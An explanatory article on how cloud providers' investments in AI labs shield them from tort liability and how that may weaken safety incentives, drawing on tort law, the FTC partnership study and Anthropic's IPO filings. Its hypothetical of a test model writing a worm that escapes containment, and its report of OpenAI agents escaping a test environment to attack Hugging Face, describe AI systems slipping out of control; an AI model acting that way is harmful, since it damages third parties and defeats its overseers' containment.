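# Liability shielding between cloud providers and AI labs, and its effect on safety incentives

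## Who pays when an AI model causes harm: the basic law and economics

Liability shielding is an arrangement in which one firm shares the gains from a risky activity while a legally separate firm is liable for the harm. Here the risky activity is developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely on much larger cloud companies for the money and computing power to do this. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each own shares in at least one lab and rent data centres to it. The cloud company profits when the lab does well, but if the lab's model injures someone, the claim goes first to the lab. Critics worry that this leaves both companies with too little reason to spend on safety. Defenders think that the separation does little harm, or that its benefits outweigh the harm.

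### An escaped worm

Suppose that a lab trains a model on its cloud partner's machines and runs it there too. During a test, researchers ask the model to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The worm gets through a flaw in the lab's containment and spreads to millions of computers, including those of hospitals and small firms. The losses come to $50 billion. None of the victims ever had a contract with the lab or the partner, and plenty of them had never heard of either. (Apart from the partner and the sum, the case comes from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, who think it plausible that existing American law would make the lab liable.)

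Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and a hundred "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. He named no cloud partner. OpenAI responded that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major lab faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

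A public interest law group had sued OpenAI over the same attack in September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do. Neither that suit nor California's will settle who pays for a disaster, because neither seeks compensation for the companies attacked. California is asking for a court order against the practices, the surrender of OpenAI's gains from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The law group is asking only for a court order, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

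### Negligence and strict liability

The worm's victims would first sue the lab in tort, the body of law that lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. They wouldn't need to have had a contract with the lab. In the United States, tort law comes mostly from court decisions, and each state has its own version.

The most general tort is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A lab owes that care to everyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, at least for injury and property damage. Courts judge reasonable care partly by industry practice, so a lab that skipped containment measures common among its rivals would struggle to defend itself. The victims would also have to trace their losses to the lab's model, which may be hard if a worm reached them through a million other machines. In California, a 2025 law stops defendants from arguing in their defence that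 the AI acted on its own.

Negligence law compensates people for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances (Ramakrishnan 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). A clinic whose equipment the worm destroyed has a good claim, but a supplier that only lost a week's orders because the clinic was shut has a much weaker one. The lab could therefore owe well under $50 billion in damages even if it lost in court.

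Under strict liability, by contrast, a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Building a model that can write computer worms might conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks courts are unlikely to extend it to AI as long as they see AI as socially useful.

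Product liability, the law on defective products, is strict in some respects and closer to negligence in others. Whether it covers AI models is unsettled, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. (In the European Union, a directive taking effect in December 2026 makes it easier to claim for defective commercial AI software.) In Ramakrishnan's judgment, ordinary negligence is therefore the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. The worm case would then depend on whether the lab's containment was good enough.

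Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them also encourages firms to prevent harm. A lab that expects to bear the whole cost of an escaped worm has a financial reason to build a better-sealed test environment, or not to run the test. Economists call whatever a firm spends or forgoes to make harm less likely or less severe "care". How much care the threat of damages induces depends on how much the firm expects to actually pay.

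### When the lab cannot pay

Suppose the court finds the lab liable for the full $50 billion, but the lab's assets and insurance together come to $20 billion. The lab is then "judgment-proof", meaning that it cannot pay in full the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either way the loss is $30,000. His larger example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The company may build a plant that it would not build if it had to bear the full risk, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

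Negligence law can give a company a financial reason to take care even against harms it could never fully pay for. Ramakrishnan shows this with the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion loss, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of a $5 trillion loss. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either accident would ruin it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, in which case it would owe nothing. Ramakrishnan's earlier work with van der Merwe and others was therefore a little too strong in concluding that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms bigger than the company itself. The incentive does have limits, since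 in Shavell's analysis a firm whose assets are small enough compared with the cost of proper care does better to be negligent and risk being held liable.

### Why the partner's money is out of reach

In the worm case, $30 billion of damage remains unpaid, even though the lab's cloud partner is a shareholder that could cover it many times over. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its debts. If the lab goes bankrupt, the partner's shares may become worthless, but the rest of its wealth is safe.

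The usual defence of limited liability is that it lets companies raise money more cheaply. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) accept this defence for debts that arise from contracts but reject it for torts. They distinguish between voluntary and involuntary creditors. A bank that lends to a lab is a voluntary creditor because it can look at the lab's assets beforehand and then charge more interest, ask for security, demand a guarantee from the shareholders or refuse the loan. The hospital with the ruined computers is an involuntary creditor because it had no chance to bargain before the worm arrived. Limited liability therefore lets the lab's owners decide on their own how much of their property to expose to the hospital's claim.

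Some people fall in between, such as a paying user of the lab's chatbot. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether the person could have assessed the risk in advance and declined to deal with the firm. If so, they would keep limited liability; if not, they would treat the person as an involuntary creditor, like the hospital. An ordinary user probably could not assess the chance that a lab will lose control of a model, but did choose to sign up, unlike the worm's victims.

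When a company goes bankrupt, creditors who hold security over its assets collect before tort victims do, and the victims share what is left with the ordinary creditors. A cloud partner that the lab owed for computing would be one of those ordinary creditors. The hospital would be unable to collect from the partner and might also have to compete with it for the lab's remaining money.

Liability shielding predates AI. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put their dangerous operations into separate subsidiaries to protect the rest of the business. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, began as independent organisations, and the cloud companies invested in them later. But a liability shield works the same whether or not anyone created it on purpose. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, calls limited liability for torts a costly economic mistake in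 general, and does not confine that criticism to owners who planned to abuse it.

### Shareholder, supplier and seller

Limited liability protects a cloud company only in its role as a shareholder in an AI lab. The company may also have two other roles in the lab's business, and each exposes it to a different kind of claim. Whether Microsoft is liable for what OpenAI's models do therefore depends on which role the claim concerns.

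As a shareholder, the partner can normally lose only its stake. Courts can disregard the company's separate existence and make its owners pay, which is called veil piercing, but they rarely do so.

As a supplier of computing, the partner is protected because a supplier generally answers only for its own conduct. Limited liability doesn't help it here, because nobody is suing it as an owner. The partner could be liable if it had been careless, supplied something defective, or knowingly given substantial help to another's wrong (aiding and abetting), but renting out machines that worked as promised is none of these. If it had helped to run the test environment, and its staff had seen the worm leaving and done nothing, the victims would have a real case against it. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that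 host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

The partner may also sell the lab's model to its own customers under its own name, as Microsoft has done by building its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. This position probably carries the greatest liability risk of the three. Product liability covers manufacturers, distributors and retailers, and a company that puts its brand on someone else's product is generally liable as if it had made the product. But this applies only if courts treat models as products. It also would not help the victims of the worm, which escaped from a test before anyone had sold anything. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability does not cover harm from a model that a developer is only using internally.

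Real disputes will not always fit these roles neatly. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 suit over a killing. The plaintiff alleges that Microsoft, through a joint safety board, approved the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o while knowing that OpenAI had cut its testing short. Because that claim concerns Microsoft's own decision, Microsoft's status as a shareholder in OpenAI is no defence to it.

### Three meanings of "enterprise liability"

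One proposed way around the shield is enterprise liability, a term that lawyers unfortunately use for at least three different things.

In one sense, enterprise liability means that a business should bear the typical accident costs of its activity, whether or not it was at fault. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, sets out the fairness argument that those who benefit from an activity should bear the cost of its characteristic injuries. The classic example is workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work without any proof of carelessness. Under this rule, the hospital in the worm case would not have to prove negligence. The rule alone would not settle whether the hospital could collect from anyone but the lab, although a cloud partner that shares the profits is an obvious candidate on Keating's reasoning.

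Enterprise liability can also mean treating affiliated companies as one. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a man was run over by a taxi whose corporate owner had only two cabs and the minimum insurance. The person who owned that company had nine more like it. Enterprise liability would let the victim collect from all ten companies. *The Rise of Corporate Cross-Entity Liability* lists it, alongside veil piercing and two other doctrines, among the main ways to hold one company liable for harm that another primarily caused. *Risky Business* (2017) argues for using it on behalf of tort victims when a corporate group runs a risky business.

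Industry-wide liability makes the producers of a dangerous product jointly liable when a victim cannot show whose product did the damage. It could matter if nobody could tell which lab's model had written the worm, but it does not depend on who owns or finances whom.

The meaning from the taxi case is the relevant one for cloud partnerships. Under it, legally separate firms that run one business together are treated as a single debtor for the harm the business causes. Even this meaning is a stretch, because the ten taxi companies had the same owner, whereas a cloud partner owns only part of its lab, and the lab has other investors and sometimes other cloud suppliers. Anyone who wants to treat the two as one enterprise has to explain why investment and a supply contract should count for as much as common ownership.

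### What the dispute turns on

Google invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models. If the worm came from one of Google's models, the victims could sue Google and seek the full $50 billion from its assets. They could normally collect only from Anthropic's assets if the worm came from an Anthropic model. The question is whether this difference leads labs and their partners to spend too little on safety.

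Shielding an AI lab's partners from liability may not weaken safety incentives. If the lab can pay for any harm it is likely to cause, victims do not need the partners' money, and the lab already faces the full damages. If courts can reach the partners anyway, through their conduct as suppliers or sellers or by piercing the corporate veil, the shield protects them less than it appears to. And firms protected from liability may take as much care as other firms because they are concerned about their reputation, future profits or regulators. The case for changing the law is strong only if labs could not pay, courts would not reach the partners, and protected firms do take less care.

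## What cloud providers gain from AI labs and what they stand to lose

Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn money from AI labs by owning shares in them, renting computing to them and taking a cut when customers pay for the labs' models. If an accident forced a lab to pay large damages, the lab's shares would lose value, including those its cloud partner owns. The partner would still collect computing fees and its cut of sales unless the lab could no longer pay or sell. How much a partner would lose from an accident therefore depends on how it makes money from the lab, and public information on that is incomplete.

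### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The fullest official account of the early contracts comes from staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff used the information the companies supplied until September 2024, along with press reports and public statements. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google.

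Each investor stood to gain if its lab became more valuable. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares. The nature of Microsoft's stake wasn't public at the time, but press reports said the profits it could receive were capped at $92 billion. Press reports also described revenue sharing in all three partnerships. The staff found support for this in internal documents from more than one partnership, but redacted the details.

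The cloud companies' influence over the labs varied. At least one contract gave the cloud company advance notice of the lab's important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024, and the investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Some contracts gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment. At least one effectively stopped the lab from releasing a model on its own before launching it on the cloud company's platform.

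Several contracts also gave the cloud company access to the lab's core technology, such as its models, training methods or source code, sometimes with the right to commercialise it. Shareholders usually lose the business along with their shares when a company collapses, but with such rights Microsoft might keep much of the business even if its shares in OpenAI became worthless. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

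In return for the investments, the labs promised to spend heavily on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic reportedly committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google, and OpenAI committed unspecified billions to Microsoft. The FTC staff called this circular spending and noted that it may reduce the investor's potential losses.

Some invented numbers make the reason clearer. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on the company's cloud, and the computing costs the company $2.5 billion to provide. If the lab then goes bankrupt, the shares are worthless, but the company has already had its $4 billion back as payment for computing. It is out of pocket by $2.5 billion. (The true loss is larger if it turned away other paying customers to make room for the lab.)

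A cloud provider would also keep its machines if the lab failed. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that its partner's spending commitment had limited downside, because the company could resell the infrastructure or use it internally even in the "improbable case of default". This protects the provider only while there is other demand for the capacity. If an accident bankrupted one lab, its rivals would presumably still want the machines, unless the accident was bad enough to put customers or governments off AI altogether.

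At least one cloud company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and negotiated by different teams. FTC staff were sceptical because internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

Two commissioners warned against reading too much into the study. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish it but objected to a section on how the partnerships might affect competition. He thought such a quick study of only three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, "or even about the partnerships themselves". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him and called the evidence "snapshots". They objected mainly to the staff's predictions, so their criticism casts little doubt on the contract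 terms the staff had read. A more serious gap is that the staff's list of key terms, compiled for a study of competition, doesn't cover who pays when a model causes harm.

### How the deals have changed

The sums have since grown much larger. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors. Microsoft then held roughly 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion at the time. (Its percentage has probably fallen since, because other investors have bought in.) Under the terms OpenAI published at the time, Microsoft kept its rights to the code for running OpenAI's models and to their weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

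Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement again in 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032, but OpenAI may now sell its models through other clouds, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to an undisclosed total, and has guaranteed these payments only through 2030. Because the payments are a share of revenue, not profit, any damages OpenAI pays do not change them.

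Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That is well above the $13.75 billion that Microsoft had reportedly invested by the time of the FTC study, although Microsoft hasn't said how much of the revenue is profit. In the next quarter, Microsoft booked another $10 billion from OpenAI, which was about 11% of its total revenue and, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), more than it made from Xbox.

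Microsoft would lose revenue if OpenAI failed. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis attributing around 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI. OpenAI might also leave computing bills unpaid. But Microsoft would still have a licence to the models, and data centres that it could rent to someone else.

Anthropic has promised even more to its partners than OpenAI has promised to Microsoft. By November 2026 it had agreed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the computing capacity. It can get out of a commitment if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach,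 and it can cancel any part of Microsoft's capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

Cloud providers have also invested in AI labs. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion under an agreement signed in April and offered up to $15 billion more. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes two conditions on the further money, neither of which concerns safety. Amazon's arrives in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, and Google can hold back some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

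| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Cloud spending promised then | Cloud spending promised by November 2026 | Partner's shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | $250 billion | About 27% (October 2025) |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | At least $110.0 billion | 14.7% (projected, November 2026) |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion | 13.7% (projected, November 2026) |

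The partners' large shareholdings in Anthropic carry almost no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, lists "strategic business partners" as the main holders of its Class N shares, which normally carry no voting rights. An independent trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Amazon and Google therefore can't use their shares to make Anthropic more or less careful. They may have other leverage, since Anthropic would struggle to replace their computing. Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

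Cloud providers also no longer invest in just one lab each. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to index.vn, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. A cloud provider that has invested in two rival labs stands to lose less if one fails, because some of that lab's customers would presumably move to the other.

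### Following Amazon's money

Amazon's deal with Anthropic is the easiest to trace because Anthropic had to publish much of it before its shares began trading in November 2026.

Amazon has invested about $13 billion in Anthropic: the $8 billion that the FTC staff recorded and $5 billion from 2026. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing over ten years, or about $11 billion a year. Even if Anthropic spent Amazon's whole investment on Amazon's cloud, the circular spending that worried the FTC staff would cover only about an eighth of that minimum, or a quarter if Amazon also provided the further $15 billion. The rest has to come from other investors and from Anthropic's customers, many of whom can cut their spending or leave at short notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

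Amazon also sells Anthropic's Claude models to its own cloud customers through a service called Bedrock. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon and other cloud companies made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. In BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), the lawyer Richard Werner sees Amazon mainly as a distributor and supplier, without the kind of rights to a lab's technology that Microsoft has. He knows of no widely reported revenue-sharing deal between Amazon and Anthropic, but the press reports that FTC staff relied on did describe one. The reporters may have meant the marketplace fees, but the published record doesn't show whether they did.

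Cloud providers' biggest gain so far has come from their shares in AI labs. In April 2026 Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at about $74 billion, based on a funding round that had valued the company at $380 billion (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic then went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). A 14.7% stake at that price is worth about $220 billion, roughly seventeen times what Amazon paid. The shares rose on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). A 14.7% stake exceeds the 12% ceiling in Amazon's agreement with Anthropic, but Amazon can waive the ceiling.

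Suppose the escaped worm came from an Anthropic model and Anthropic paid the full $50 billion in damages. If Anthropic's market value fell by the same amount, Amazon's stake would lose about $7 billion. The stake doesn't by itself distort Amazon's incentives, because Amazon bears the same fraction of Anthropic's losses as it receives of its profits. But Anthropic would still owe Amazon about $11 billion a year for computing, and none of the damages would come out of that. If Anthropic could earn more by running a riskier model on more machines, Amazon would collect all of the extra computing fees and bear about a seventh of the extra damages.

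If the damages were large enough to destroy Anthropic, Amazon's stake in it would be worthless. Amazon would lose the $13 billion it invested and more than $200 billion in paper gains. It would also lose a very large customer, though it would keep the data centres.

Amazon might even recover some of its money before the victims did. About $6.2 billion of its investment is still in interest-free loans. When they fall due, Amazon may choose to be repaid by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. American bankruptcy law generally preserves this right, called set-off, so Amazon could recover part of its loans at full value while the hospital waited for a share of whatever was left.

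Economists who study accidents would probably pay more attention to the $220 billion than to the $13 billion. They look at the most a firm's owners can lose if it causes harm, which for a shareholder is the current value of its shares. On that view, Amazon has a very strong interest in Anthropic not destroying itself. But the $220 billion figure is unstable. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Amazon could also reduce its exposure by selling, since its non-voting shares generally convert to ordinary shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

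### Indemnities and damage caps

Contracts between a lab and its cloud partner can change who ends up paying for an accident. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal losses, so if the hospital sued the partner for careless containment and won, the partner might be able to make the lab pay. A damage cap limits what one party can recover from the other. If faulty equipment in the partner's data centre let the worm out, a cap might stop the lab from recovering most of its losses from the partner.

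Neither kind of term binds the hospital, which never signed the contract. An indemnity from a lab is worth only what the lab can pay. A partner facing a $1 billion claim could probably rely on one. In the worm case, where the lab runs out of money after $20 billion, the partner would have to pay any judgment against it itself. Indemnities therefore protect partners less against disasters that would also leave victims unpaid than against moderate accidents.

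The liability terms between the labs and their partners are secret. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviews the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, but not the contracts under which Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply cloud computing, where one would expect to find an indemnity or a liability cap. The exhibits do cover indemnification, but companies going public normally file a standard agreement that protects their own directors and officers. Anthropic also blacked out parts of the exhibits, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the capacity milestones behind Amazon's and several of the prices at which loans convert into shares.

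OpenAI's contracts are even harder to examine because it isn't a listed company and has made no such filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI, most without disclosed cancellation terms. The partners' own filings fill few of the gaps. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed in 2026, and found only four of eighteen relationships named on both sides. Amazon's was one of the four, but Google's and Microsoft's were not.

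The terms that cloud companies publish for ordinary customers are weak evidence of what they agree with AI labs. Amazon's standard agreement caps what it owes a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, and makes customers cover Amazon's losses from certain claims they cause. For Anthropic, that cap would be about $11 billion. But a customer that commits $110 billion has surely negotiated its own contract, and outsiders can't tell whether that contract is more favorable to the lab or to Amazon than the standard one.

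The cloud companies have been much more open about what they promise the businesses that use AI models. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay if they lose, as long as they used the product's built-in filters. Google has made a similar promise that also covers the data used to train its models. Amazon has made one for the output of its own models, and Anthropic also offers copyright protection to business customers.

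These promises show that cloud companies will accept liability for what a model does, even if someone else developed it, when doing so helps them sell. Whether Microsoft can then recover the money from OpenAI is also undisclosed. But the promises concern intellectual property, so none of them would help the hospital. Business customers get this protection because they can refuse to deal without it, as Hansmann and Kraakman's voluntary creditors can.

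### Labs inside a larger company

Google and Meta also develop advanced models themselves and release them under their own names. Google does this through its in-house lab, Google DeepMind. Plaintiffs have no separate lab to sue first, and the company that profits from the models is also the one that owes any damages.

Google would bear the full cost of a $50 billion accident with Gemini, its own model. If Claude caused the same damage and Anthropic paid the whole bill, Google would lose only about $7 billion through its 13.7% stake in Anthropic, and it would keep renting computing to Anthropic. Google therefore has about seven times as strong a financial reason to prevent the Gemini accident.

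The position of xAI, Elon Musk's lab, is less clear. It is now SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX. A subsidiary is a legally separate company, so limited liability protects SpaceX from SpaceXAI's debts much as it protects Amazon from Anthropic's. SpaceX does have more to lose, because a parent that owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary also bears nearly all of its losses, until the subsidiary is worth nothing. (SpaceXAI is a supplier too. It has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing, though after early 2027 Zinner found that either side can cancel at 90 days' notice.)

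When a corporate group owns its AI lab, victims can claim against the group's wealth only if the company that develops or releases the model also holds that wealth. Google or Meta could in principle move its AI research into a thinly funded subsidiary, as the tobacco companies did with their dangerous operations. The parent could keep the data centres and rent them to the subsidiary, which is roughly the arrangement between Amazon and Anthropic, though they are independent companies.

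## The case that the partnerships weaken safety incentives

Critics of liability shielding start from the judgment-proof problem. A lab with $10 billion to lose has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $10 billion one. They can add that the labs' cloud partners profit from the labs' growth and could pay for a much larger disaster than a small lab could, but would normally owe the victims nothing.

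### How a limit on losses reduces care

Shavell put the judgment-proof problem into a simple model. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident when it spends that much, and h the harm if the accident happens. Extra care makes an accident less likely, but each additional dollar helps less than the one before. Society as a whole bears both the cost of care and the harm, so the best level of care is the x that minimises

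x + p(x)h.

The second term is the expected harm, or the harm multiplied by its probability. At the best level of care, spending one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

The firm does a different sum. Let y be the amount at stake, the most that its owners can lose. If the firm is strictly liable, an accident costs it either h or y, whichever is smaller, so it chooses the x that minimises

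x + p(x)·min(h, y).

When the amount a firm stands to lose (y) is at least as large as the harm from a disaster (h), self-interest leads the firm to take the right amount of care. When y is smaller, the firm takes too little. If it has $10 billion at stake and a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, each dollar of expected harm it prevents saves it only ten cents. It will therefore pass up any precaution that prevents less than ten dollars of expected harm per dollar spent, although society would want every precaution that prevents more than one.

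Suppose a lab is considering a safeguard that costs $100 million and would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million, five times its cost. But a lab with $10 billion at stake would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million, so it would refuse. It would adopt the safeguard only if it had more than $20 billion at stake, because half a percent of $20 billion is $100 million.

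Negligence law can change the lab's decision. If courts regard the safeguard as part of reasonable care, installing it saves the lab its entire expected loss, which is 1% of what it has to lose. The safeguard is worth buying if it saves more than $100 million, so the lab will buy it once it has more than $10 billion to lose, half as much as under strict liability. The table compares what labs of different sizes would save.

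| Amount the lab has at stake | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

The negligence column assumes that a court would ask about this particular safeguard. Weil, a law professor, gives reasons to doubt that in *Your AI Breaks It?*. After a car accident, he points out, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large car. He expects courts to treat AI cases the same way. A lab that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the model's guardrails were unlikely to hold. So if the $100 million safeguard is new and no rival uses it, negligence law may give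 even a very rich lab no reason to buy it.

A lab also decides whether to run a risk at all. Suppose training a certain model would earn it $600 million and carry a 1% chance of the $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so nobody should train the model unless it would bring large benefits to other people. A lab with only $10 billion at stake faces an expected loss of $100 million, so it goes ahead. Negligence law doesn't prevent this, because a lab that takes reasonable care never pays for the harm that remains, however rich it is.

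Shavell's model assumes, for convenience, that care costs effort and not money, but dropping that assumption makes little difference when disasters are rare. If care costs money, a firm facing possible bankruptcy has reason to spend a little more on it, since after an accident the victims would have taken that money anyway. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, credit Beard with showing that such firms may even take too much care. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's result. For the lab, the effect is small because, with the safeguard in place, there is only a 0.5% chance that it goes bankrupt and would have lost the $100 million regardless. That reduces the safeguard's expected cost by $500,000, and the lab would still be $49.5 million worse off for buying it.

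A more obvious objection is that the owners of OpenAI or Anthropic now have far more than $10 billion to lose, mostly in future profits. Critics answer that the worst disasters could be bigger too. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares them with the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. If every sum in the example is a hundred times larger, a lab with $1 trillion at stake refuses to spend $10 billion on a safeguard against a $10 trillion disaster. The argument works at any scale, as long as the harm could greatly exceed what the owners would lose.

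### Why a rich shareholder doesn't help

Hansmann and Kraakman begin with the wealthy sole shareholder of a company whose accidents could cost more than the company is worth. Limited liability gives this shareholder a reason to spend too little on precautions. It also makes some businesses worth owning even though they do more harm than good, because the victims bear part of the cost. In this simple case, making the shareholder pay whatever the company can't would remove both problems.

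Hansmann and Kraakman assume that the shareholder cares only about average outcomes and has no special aversion to large losses. That assumption is doubtful for a person but reasonable for a big corporation, which has many other businesses and whose own shareholders have diversified investments. It fits Amazon and Microsoft fairly well. A founder with everything invested in one lab might worry about a 1% chance of ruin, while a cloud company with stakes in two labs has less reason to.

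Limited liability can also make a company the wrong size. A small taxi firm has a reason not to grow, because victims of its existing cabs could seize any cab it adds. Hansmann and Kraakman expect that a firm may instead grow too large if it runs a small risk of a catastrophe costing far more than the firm is worth, and if that risk grows faster than its output, since most of the extra risk falls on other people. Their example is the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. The same reasoning applies to AI labs if more powerful models are also disproportionately more dangerous.

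Victims may not even get everything the company has. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a company with $10 million in assets and $50 million of insurance that causes $150 million of damage. The victims have a two-thirds chance of winning in court, but they could collect at most $60 million, so a trial is worth $40 million to them on average. They would do better to accept $45 million from the insurer, and the shareholders would then lose nothing. If the shareholders had to pay whatever damages the company and its insurance couldn't, the victims would hold out for at least $100 million.

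### Companies that arrange to be poor

So far y has been fixed, but firms can choose it. Che and Spier describe how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41%. A taxi company's most valuable asset was its medallion, the city licence for a cab, then worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that accident victims found little left to seize, and large fleets split themselves into companies with two or three medallions each.

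Oil companies have done something similar with shipping. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, Shell announced after the *Exxon Valdez* spill that it would use independent contractors to carry crude oil, to insulate itself from liability for spills. Che and Spier add that the French company Elf Aquitaine, after a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, decided to give up ownership of its oil before shipping it to American refineries.

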